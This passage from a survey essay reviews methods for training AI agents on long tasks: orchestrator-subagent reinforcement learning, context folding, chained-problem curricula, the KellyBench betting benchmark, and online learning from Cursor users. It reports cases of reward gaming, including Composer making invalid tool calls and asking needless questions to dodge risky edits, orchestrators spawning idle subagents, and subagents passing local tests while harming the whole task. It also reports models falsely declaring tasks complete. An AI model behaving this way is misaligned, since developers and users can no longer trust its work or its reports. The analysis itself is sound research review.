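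Grading the planner still takes a lot of computation, though. Comparing 16 plans takes 16,000 steps, as many as 16 undivided attempts. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes this problem in current systems, where the planner usually gets its reward only after several rounds of delegation and all the subagents' work. If the 20 workers can run at the same time, the wait for a grade falls from 1,000 steps to little more than 50, but the computation stays the same.

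Splitting a task helps only under three conditions:

- **The parts can be graded.** Tests can check a payment page, but it is harder to say whether the first week of a research project went well.
- **The parts are nearly independent.** A worker should be able to do its part without knowing most of what the others did.
- **Good parts add up to a good whole.** If every part passes its own test, the complete task should usually succeed.

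### From options to ArCHer

The idea is much older than language models. In feudal reinforcement learning, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in the early 1990s, a manager sets a goal for a sub-manager and rewards it for reaching that goal, even if the goal was a poor choice. In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the options framework. An option is a policy for part of a task, with rules for where it can start and when it stops, so an agent can choose "leave the room" as a single action. Zhang credits ArCHer with pioneering hierarchical training for language agents in early 2024. ArCHer trains a critic to judge whole messages, then uses it to train the policy that writes each message token by token. It divides an episode into turns, whereas newer systems divide it into subtasks.

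### Kimi K2.5's agent swarm

*SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which one orchestrator plans the task and creates subagents while it works, giving each its own role, tools and context. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot trained only the orchestrator of such a system. The subagents were frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and Moonshot treated their reports like the output of any other tool. It chose this approach because some subagents can do badly when the final answer is correct, or well when it is wrong. It also expected training everything together to be unstable. It started with small subagents to save computation and later switched to larger ones.

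The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

λ₁ × (reward for creating subagents) + λ₂ × (reward for subtasks finished) + (reward for the final result)

Without the first part of the reward, the orchestrator tended to do all the work itself. With only that part added, it could earn reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewarded finished subtasks. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that the reward eventually depended only on the final result.

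Moonshot also limited the number of critical steps in each attempt, which is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch 20 subagents that work for 50 steps each, the attempt uses 51 critical steps. If one of those subagents takes 200 steps instead, the total is 201. The orchestrator therefore gains nothing by creating extra subagents unless they shorten the longest branch.

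On BrowseComp, the swarm scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for Kimi K2.5 as a single agent. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts into a table, the swarm scored 79.0% against 72.7% and reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times as fast. These figures compare a whole swarm with one agent, so they don't show how much of the gain came from training the orchestrator. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other industrial system whose developer explicitly disclosed training an orchestrator this way. Moonshot says the next version, K2.6, can use up to 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps, but those figures don't describe how it was trained.

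### Training the subagents as well

*WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a lead agent and its subagents together. Both roles used the same 4-billion-parameter model, and every agent in an attempt received the same advantage, based on the final table. The lead agent could launch 10 subagents per turn for up to 10 turns, and each subagent could take 20 turns. An attempt could therefore contain well over a thousand turns, although no single agent took more than 20.

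Their results on WideSearch separate the effect of splitting the work from the effect of training. The scores are item F1, which rewards table entries for being both correct and complete:

| | Single agent | Lead agent with subagents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 28.1% | 40.0% |

Splitting the work added 11 to 12 points and training added 8 to 9. Much of the benefit of delegation was therefore available without training a model to delegate, at least on a task made up of many separate lookups. Training still took about 3,000 GPU-hours for this small model. Rollouts took up nearly 90% of the time for each update, mainly because the trainer had to wait for the slowest ones.

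In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) used separate 30-billion-parameter models for the planner and the subagent. The planner's reward depended almost entirely on the final answer. The subagent's reward was weighted 10% on correct formatting, 40% on the final answer and 50% on another model's judgment of how well the subagent had done its subtask. Training both models gave better results on three search benchmarks than training only the planner. A single agent earned the lowest rewards during training, but it had half as many GPUs.

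### Context folding

A single agent can also split its own work. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced context folding, in which the agent opens a branch for a subtask, works there, and returns to the main thread with a short report. The system removes the rest of the branch from the agent's context when the subtask ends, whereas ordinary compaction happens whenever the context is full.

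Sun and colleagues trained one 36-billion-parameter model on both the main thread and the branches, with nothing frozen. Each attempt received a pass-or-fail reward, and the trainer subtracted penalties from particular stretches of it: 1 for work left in the main thread once that thread had filled half the window, 0.2 for straying from a branch's subtask, and 1 for a failed tool call. The table compares versions of the agent after reinforcement learning:

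| Agent | Context window | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps its full history | 327,680 tokens | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summarises when the window is full | 32,768 tokens | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folds, outcome reward only | 32,768 tokens | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folds, with penalties | 32,768 tokens | 62.0% | 58.0% |

On BrowseComp-Plus, the main thread of the best version averaged about 8,000 tokens, while the whole attempt used over 100,000. The outcome reward alone was not enough to teach the agent when to open and close branches. When the agent was trained with only that reward, its main thread grew to 22,000 tokens and it finished fewer tasks within the limit than before training.

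Each training step took less time with folding than with the full history, even though the branches run one after another. Sun and colleagues also trained a version with parallel branches. It read 110 web pages per question instead of 80 but scored about the same, at 61.3%.

Folding creates its own training problem because each summary the agent writes changes what it will see for the rest of the attempt. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the training signal for summaries separately from the signal for other actions. It also trains on only some segments of each attempt, and reports that its method makes training about five times as fast.

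### Dividing credit among agents

Splitting a task replaces one credit assignment problem with another. If the final answer is wrong, the planner may have set the wrong subtasks, a subagent may have made a mistake, or the planner may have ignored a good report. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their shared reward cannot distinguish bad planning from bad execution. Of the 42 credit assignment methods that Zhang audited, only 7 explicitly deal with how one agent's actions change another's.

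*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes LEAD-RL, a method that uses a separate model to label each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. That model can see the correct answer and the evidence the subagent found, but not the team's final answer. A helpful report can receive only positive credit, a harmful one can receive only negative credit, and a neutral one receives the team's credit. For example, a subagent that correctly rules out one candidate is not penalized if the main agent then picks the wrong candidate anyway.

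They compared this with simpler training on BrowseComp, starting each time from a model that had already learned from examples:

| Training | Accuracy | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples only | 72.5% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Main agent trained, subagents frozen | 70.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Both trained, shared credit | 71.0% | 13.8% | 323 |
| Both trained, credit by report (LEAD-RL) | 73.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

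Both simpler kinds of reinforcement learning made the system less accurate. LEAD-RL's one-point gain over the starting model could be chance, since random variation would typically move each score on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions by about that much. The 39% fall in critical steps is more convincing. Total token use stayed high, at 337,000 per question, compared with 331,000 before any of this training.

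The result for frozen subagents conflicts with Hong and colleagues' finding that training only the planner beats a single agent, though that comparison used a different baseline. Wu and colleagues suggest that freezing the subagents can backfire if the updated model plays both roles after training, because the planner then works with subagents that differ from the ones it trained with.

Another solution is to train the planner and the workers differently. *SCAD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the planner full credit or blame for the final result, but gives workers only credit. Workers learn from their mistakes through feedback from a stronger teacher model, which sees only the current subtask. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the method averaged about 46% across 11 search and question-answering benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for Sun and colleagues' folding method and 36.3% for GRPO.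 But the teacher itself scored 45.6%, so the method may be less useful for developers who are training their most capable model.

A trainer can also separate planning from execution by generating several plans and running several attempts at each. *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026), from Accenture, describes a system that does this for web tasks. With four plans and four attempts at each, the trainer can compare the plans by their average results and compare each attempt with the others that used the same plan. This takes 16 full attempts, the same number as many GRPO groups use, but each comparison includes only four plans or four attempts.

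### When every part passes and the whole fails

A subagent with its own grade can learn to pass its own test in ways that harm the whole task. For example, one subagent might make its payment page pass by changing a date format that another subagent's invoices depend on. If each of 20 subagents has a 2% chance of causing hidden damage like this, about a third of finished projects will contain some. For this reason, Hong and colleagues tied 40% of the subagent's reward to the final answer. They warn that too much weight on local quality teaches subagents to improve scores that do not contribute to success, while too much weight on the final answer makes their grades noisy.

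Mistakes also arise between the parts. *DynaFlow* (2026) found that in a system where only the main agent learns, failures to pass on information could lead the whole workflow to a wrong answer. Small errors in the parts also add up quickly. WideSeek-R1 achieved an item F1 of 40% but got the entire table right only 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the single agent. Checking the complete result would catch many of these errors, but it would bring back the late, expensive grade that splitting was meant to avoid.

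### Divisions that exclude the best approach

A robot rewarded for leaving a room quickly will learn to use the nearest door, even if another door would get it to its destination sooner. Its whole route can therefore be worse than necessary even when each part is the best possible. A coding agent could have the same problem if its planner always divides projects into a database, a server and a website, even when the best solution needs no database.

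Modern swarms reduce this problem by choosing the division during the task. In *E$^3$-Orch* (2026), the orchestrator can also revise its plan, and training assigns credit to each milestone. But most of these systems still fix the number of levels. Sun and colleagues don't allow a branch to open further branches, and Xu and colleagues found that letting subagents create their own subagents severely destabilised training.

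This limit matters more as tasks get longer. With two levels, a task of a million steps needs something like a planner that makes 1,000 decisions and workers that take 1,000 steps each. Three levels would reduce each level to about 100 steps or decisions, but only if developers can train nested delegation reliably.

### Is work that splits easily really long?

The tasks that best suit this approach may not be long in the relevant sense. METR does not count work as long if many people could easily do it in parallel, such as searching for a few facts in ten million words. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

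Suppose a server crashes under heavy load and needs 20 repairs of 50 steps each. The numbers are the same as in the earlier example, but the planner can't describe the second repair until the first has exposed the next fault. The workers must run in sequence, so the task still takes at least 1,000 steps. The parts are also hard to grade. A worker could stop the crash by restarting the server whenever it fails, which would pass a simple test and hide the next fault. The twelfth worker may also need to know why the third raised a time limit, and the third's report may not include the reason.

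Splitting can still help with some of this work. Several subagents could investigate possible causes of one crash at the same time, and folding would keep their searches out of the main agent's context. But the benefit should be smaller than on search tasks, which is consistent with Sun and colleagues' results. Compared with keeping the full history, folding added 8 points on web research but only 0.6 on software bugs, or three tasks out of 500. The software result is weak evidence about long debugging, because more than 90% of those bugs would take a person less than an hour to fix.

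Their most impressive test of length combined up to 50 separate questions into one request. The agent opened an average of 33 branches, although it had trained on tasks that needed at most 10. But by METR's definition, this is a short task done 50 times. When each step depends on the last, the planner still has to learn from complete attempts, and adding workers does little to shorten them.

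## Does training on short tasks produce competence at long ones?

If a model could learn what it needs from tasks that take minutes and then apply it to tasks that take days, training would require very few long attempts, and the cost of each would hardly matter. There is good evidence that short tasks can teach some of the skills long work requires, but much less evidence that they can teach all of them.

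### Small gains in accuracy add up

Suppose that, as with the combination lock, a single mistake ruins the whole task. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes t steps with probability p^t, so the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
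| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that slow progress on short tests can hide fast progress on long tasks. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete. Each further halving of the error rate doubles that length again, even though it adds less to accuracy than the previous halving did.

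Training on single steps would also take less compute than training on long tasks, if the trainer could grade each step. GRPO learns only from groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. When the model gets 99.9% of steps right, only 0.8% of groups of eight single-step attempts include a failure, so the trainer has to run about 1,000 steps to get one useful group. At the same accuracy, the model completes a 693-step task half the time, and a useful group takes about 5,600 steps. The mistake in a failed attempt could also be at any of the 693 steps.

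All of this assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects a mistake.

### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's results. He measured length in human working time and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of it. The 50% time horizon, T, is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element, and the chance of completing a task of length t is

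2^(−t/T)

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The model predicts that the 80% time horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and that the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, or about a quarter rather than a third, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

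Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. If so, halving the failure rate per minute would double the time horizon, and developers could achieve much of that reduction by training on short tasks.

The model fit people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would predict a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks. They actually succeeded more than 20% of the time.

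In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the assumption of a constant rate. Another analyst had fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success is

2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimate of k was below 1 for every AI model and typically about 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for agents and people with the same 50% time horizon:

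| Task length | Constant failure rate | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tenth of the time horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the time horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the time horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the time horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse on short ones. The value of k changed little as models improved. Newer models fail less often throughout a task, but their failure rate does not fall any faster as the task goes on.

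The failure rate may fall because an agent that gets through the early part of a task has usually understood it. It may also fall because METR's tasks vary in difficulty. Agents fail quickly on the hard ones, so more and more of the remaining attempts are on easy tasks, and the average failure rate falls even if the rate on each task is constant. Ord pointed out this second possibility in his original paper. METR's data also can't show how errors build up over otherwise identical steps, because its longer tasks are usually harder too.

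The choice of curve matters most when estimating time horizons at high success rates. For an agent with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, the half-life model gives a 99% time horizon of about 10 minutes, and the Weibull curve gives 37 seconds. The curve METR uses gives roughly 12 minutes, based on Ord's comparison, which puts it at about 20 times the Weibull figure. METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the data almost equally well. This uncertainty matters in practice because, as METR notes, some tasks are not worth automating unless the success rate is at least 98%. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reports a similar problem with forecasts, where four reasonable models fit METR's results equally well but disagree strongly about future growth.

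### Giving the model the plan

An agent can fail at a long task because it chose a bad plan or because it carried out a good one badly. Sinha and colleagues tested only how well models carry out a plan, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge from the model. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

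All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best Qwen3 or Gemma 3 model, which had 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Larger models stayed correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even though their accuracy on the first step was nearly the same.

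The models also made more errors as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history of earlier answers. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the history was part of the cause. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further. A model with its own mistakes in the history becomes more likely to make new ones, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 with a clean history, but wrong answers still lowered their accuracy.

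Self-conditioning does not affect how long a model lasts in this test, because the test counts the first mistake as failure. It matters more in real work, where an agent can often repair a mistake and continue, because it would make further errors more likely while the agent is trying to recover.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to do this were no less accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training steers a model toward the right answer instead of toward continuing the pattern in the history. The history also left out the models' earlier reasoning, which may have made each answer depend less on previous turns. For models that didn't reason first, removing old turns helped, but asking them to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

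The researchers then tested how many additions a model could do in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models could do no more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

OpenAI is unlikely to have trained GPT-5 to add up numbers attached to words, so this reliability probably came from training on other tasks. This is encouraging evidence that skills transfer between tasks, but weaker evidence that they transfer to longer ones. DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100 additions, but these may well fit within the roughly 9,000 tokens its responses averaged by the end of training. Sinha and colleagues also note that doing well on their test is necessary but not sufficient for doing long real tasks.

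### Chaining short problems together

*H1* (Motwani, Ivanova et al., 2025) directly tests whether short problems can prepare a model for longer ones. It links school maths problems so that each answer supplies a number for the next problem. In one chain, a babysitter's earnings determine the price of a wallet in the second problem, and the money still needed for the wallet determines the length of a letter in the third. The model receives a reward only if the last answer is right.

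They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 updates at each length. For comparison, they spent the same computation on single problems alone, on five-problem chains alone, and on a random mixture of lengths. The table gives the percentage of chains each version solved:

| Problems in the chain | Before training | Single problems only | Five-problem chains only | Random mixture | Gradually longer chains |
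| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 43.4 | 12.7 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 21.4 | 20.4 | 2.0 | 36.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

Training on single problems improved the model's performance on them but hardly helped with chains of problems. This is clear evidence against the simplest version of the argument that skill at short tasks transfers to long ones.

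The formula for independent steps also overestimated accuracy on chained problems. A model that solves 82.8% of single problems should solve 68.5% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1%, a ratio of actual to predicted accuracy of 0.51. The ratio was 0.49 after training on single problems and 0.79 after training on gradually longer chains. Motwani and colleagues attribute the original gap to skills that single problems do not require, such as keeping track of intermediate results, but some of it may arise because replacing the numbers in a problem with earlier answers can make the arithmetic more awkward.

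Training on chains helped the model solve longer chains than it had practised. After training on chains of up to three problems, it solved 15.6% of four-problem chains, up from 6.7% before training. After training on chains of up to five, it solved 3.5% of six-problem chains and 2.2% of eight-problem ones, having solved none of either before. These rates are still very low, but they are high enough for some groups of attempts to contain a success, which the next stage of training requires.

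The benefits also extended to other kinds of problem:

| Test | Before training | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 64.2% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.5% |
| Propositional logic | 22.9% | 12.4% | 47.1% |
| LongBench-v2 (questions about long texts) | 35.0% | 35.3% | 37.9% |

Scores on geometry and on a simulation called the Game of Life fell by about one percentage point. The gains from school problems are useful, but the model was small and had no tools or environment.

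### What the lengthening curriculum saves

Motwani and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that gradually lengthening the chains needs exponentially fewer attempts than training at full length from the start. The argument goes like this:

1. When success is rare, the signal-to-noise ratio of an update is proportional to the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate.
2. If the model starts by getting each of H steps right half the time, it therefore needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with H, as on the combination lock.
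3. With a curriculum, the trainer adds a step only after the model has nearly mastered the previous one. To complete 100 steps half the time, the model can fail at each step about 0.7% of the time. In general, the acceptable failure rate is proportional to 1/H.
4. Near that level, failures are the rare and informative events, so the number of attempts needed for each update is proportional to H.

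If each of the H stages takes the same number of updates, the total number of attempts grows with H². The attempts also get longer, so the total number of steps grows with H³. This is much slower than exponential growth, but a task ten times as long would still take about 1,000 times as many training steps.

The proof also assumes that practice at shorter lengths can't improve the skills specific to a new length, so in this model the trainer still has to work up to full-length attempts. A curriculum helps by avoiding wasted computation on long attempts that almost always fail. The results on chains of six to eight problems suggest that the assumption is somewhat pessimistic.

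In another experiment, Motwani and colleagues kept the total number of examples the same but used more short chains and fewer long ones. The model could still reach about the same accuracy on long chains, but it needed more training computation. This trade would suit a developer who finds long tasks expensive to create, but it is less useful if the main expense is running the model.

Evidence from agents is mixed. The context-folding agent handled far more branches than it had trained on, but only for requests made up of separate questions. The small model's training collapsed on longer versions of the same task, which suggests that trainers may need to start with short episodes even when they want a model to do long tasks.

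### A season of football betting

In maths chains, the next step is clear and each problem has a right answer. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a more open-ended task, betting on a simulated season of English Premier League football. The researchers work at General Reasoning, which Ross and Chengxi Taylor lead.

Each model started with the equivalent of £100,000 and had match records going back to 1993. On each of 120 matchdays, it received the bookmakers' odds, could improve its forecasting program, and had to place at least one bet before the results arrived. A season took 500 to 1,000 tool calls, and one run of a model like GPT-5.4 cost about $2,000. At that price, the 512 attempts in a typical training update would cost about $1 million.

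All five models lost money on average, and only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit:

| Bettor | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |
| Person with two years' experience of football models | +5.1% | one run | one run |
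| AI researcher new to betting | −4.3% | one run | one run |
| Dixon-Coles, a forecasting method from the 1990s | −15.4% | one run | one run |

The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to bet. If a bet pays r pounds of profit per pound staked and wins with probability p, the rule is to stake a fraction

(rp − (1 − p)) / r

of one's money. At even odds (r = 1), a bettor who believes the chance of winning is 55% stakes 10%. If the true chance is 50%, making that bet 120 times in a row would typically lose about 45% of the bettor's money. Small forecasting errors can therefore ruin a season unless the bettor notices them and changes course.

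Many of the failures came from models not following through. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for the Kelly criterion but never used it, and in one run it accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a single match. In another run, GLM-5 wrote three reports that correctly identified the errors in its forecasts, but it kept losing money because of those errors. In 8 of the 25 runs, the model declared the task complete while the season was still going.

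The models also chose poor strategies. Grady and colleagues wrote a marking scheme for strategy with help from specialists in quantitative betting. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 26.5% on it, and the experienced person scored 73.1%. When they showed the scheme to Opus 4.6, its score rose to 55.0% and its average loss over three runs shrank to 0.7%. Giving it more than 30 research papers did not help. The improvement with the scheme suggests that the model could carry out a better strategy than the one it chose for itself, though three runs are too few to be sure when returns vary so much.

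It is harder to say how much the length of the task contributed to these losses. The models lost mainly because their forecasts were worse than the bookmakers', which a much shorter forecasting test could also have shown. The odds included a margin of about 5%, so even a bettor with average judgment would be expected to lose. The test covered only one season, and by the experienced person's own estimates, their strategy had a 38% chance of losing money. All five models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

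Chengxi Taylor offered an explanation in the AI Engineer talk where she discussed policy lag. She said the industry is "a little bit too biased towards coding and procedural task", which usually have only one or two acceptable solutions. She thinks models need more practice with uncertainty and with people who have their own aims. General Reasoning has a commercial interest in this view because it runs a platform for training environments. *KellyBench* is consistent with her explanation but doesn't test it, because Grady and colleagues did not compare a model trained on coding with one trained on open-ended tasks.

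### Which skills need long experience?

Reliability seems the easiest of these skills to learn from short tasks. A model can practise looking things up, using tools and checking results thousands of times in short episodes, and Sinha and colleagues' tests suggest that this kind of accuracy carries over to new work. The chained problems suggest that a model needs separate practice at keeping track of earlier results, but that this can start with quite short chains.

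The ability to recover from errors probably transfers in part from short tasks to long ones. Training models to reason kept them from being misled by their earlier wrong answers, but GLM-5 could explain its mistakes without fixing them. A trainer could start agents in the middle of a project that has already gone wrong and reward them for repairing it. Persistence is harder to teach in very short episodes, because the agent has few chances to give up. Teaching it may require episodes that last hours, but there is no obvious reason it would require episodes that last months.

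Strategy and the choice of research directions are the skills most likely to need long experience, because a good choice and a bad one can look the same for weeks. Models have done poorly at both, including in METR's tests of evaluation design. That shows only that they lack these skills, and longer episodes may not be the only way to teach them. The AI researcher in *KellyBench* had never worked on betting, yet did better in a week than any model did on average. This is only one person's result, but it suggests that good strategy can draw on experience from other fields.

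Trainers could also use records of finished projects to build short exercises from work whose results took months or years to arrive. *KellyBench* fits a nine-month season into a single run because the results are already known. Similarly, a trainer could show a model the early stages of an old research project and ask which direction to pursue. The model might remember the answer, though. GPT-5.4 recalled that Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City, although it still followed its forecasting program as instructed. Records also cover only the choices people made, so nobody knows what an untried research direction would have produced. *KellyBench* avoids this second problem because an agent's bets don't change the results of the matches.

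## Learning from deployment instead of long training runs

Developers could avoid much of the cost of training agents on long tasks by learning from the long tasks that customers already pay agents to do. If a customer pays $251 for an agent to rebuild a program, as in the *MirrorCode* example, the developer gets that attempt for nothing. The customer also supplies the environment and finds out whether the result works. The developer could train on 512 such attempts without spending the $129,000 they would cost in a training run, though it would still have to pay for the update and wait for the agents to finish.

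### The case for learning from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is the most ambitious version of this proposal. David Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. They argue that human writing is running out as a source of new skills, and that agents will soon learn mostly from their own experience. An agent would learn in one continuous stream over months or years. Its rewards would come from measurable results, such as exam marks or profits, instead of a person's opinion of its plan. If a user wanted to get fitter, the system could combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward and adjust the mixture if the user was unhappy, so that a little human feedback could guide a lot of learning.

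One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This shows how much a system can learn from experience when attempts are easy to make and the grade is immediate and exact. Neither condition holds for a year-long fitness plan. Silver and Sutton accept that real-world trials take time, and suggest that this may slow AI self-improvement.

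Dwarkesh Patel, whose prize question was why longer tasks hadn't slowed progress, thinks the main ability AI lacks is learning on the job. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) compares correcting a model through written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing notes to the next. His video editors became very good by noticing small things about what his audience liked, without anyone having to build them a training environment.

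In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel turned this into an objection to how developers train agents. They were paying for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't.

One reply is that teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel agrees about common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. He describes a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. A developer could train a model to do that, but it would not be worth building a new training programme for each laboratory's way of preparing slides.

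Another reply is that a model may need training in prepared environments before anyone would trust it with real work. Patel similarly credits training on checkable tasks with making agents competent enough to start gaining experience, in his 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. This weakens his earlier dilemma, because prepared environments could be a useful first stage even if on-the-job learning arrives soon. He now puts more weight on tasks that nobody can repeat. A developer can't run the same election or court case a thousand times to see which decisions mattered.

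### Cursor's code completion

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on users' responses. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

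0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor avoids policy lag by releasing the new version after each update and collecting fresh responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and most of the benefit came from showing them fewer bad ones.

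### Cursor's agent

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Release the current version and collect billions of tokens of interactions with users.
2. Turn the users' responses into rewards.
3. Update the model's weights.
4. Test the new version for any loss of ability, and release it if the results are good.

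In a comparison between groups of users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, but a company can repeat the cycle several times a day.

Composer also learned to game the reward. Cursor at first discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor stopped this by counting invalid calls as bad results. Composer then began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward again.

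Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder to fool real users than to game a benchmark, because users are trying to get something done. Real use also removes the need to simulate a user, which is much harder than simulating a computer. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake. But users can only penalize failures they notice, and a hidden bug may take months to appear.

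### Learning from users' corrections

A correction carries more information than a rejection because it includes a better answer. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used corrections to train a code-completion model at the Chinese technology company Tencent. When a programmer moves on from a place where the model could have made a suggestion, the system records the code there. Another model trims this code to a piece short enough to check in seconds. The completion model then learns to predict that piece directly.

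Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% overall, and from 25.0% to 37.6% among users outside the company. The main training set had only 50,000 examples, about 2% of the requests the service received in a day. The team also kept improving how it selected and cleaned the data during those months, so the rise does not show what extra experience alone would achieve. In a separate test on Python code, scores generally improved as the number of examples grew from 30,000 to 200,000.

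This would be harder with long tasks. A programmer can correct a line in seconds, but a customer who has to redo a week of the agent's work has gained little from using it.

### Early signals and late outcomes

Acceptance is only an early sign of whether work was good. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system, similar to Cursor's, that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user is still thinking about it. Even a final correction may be a poor guide, since Dong and colleagues warn that some are quick hacks.

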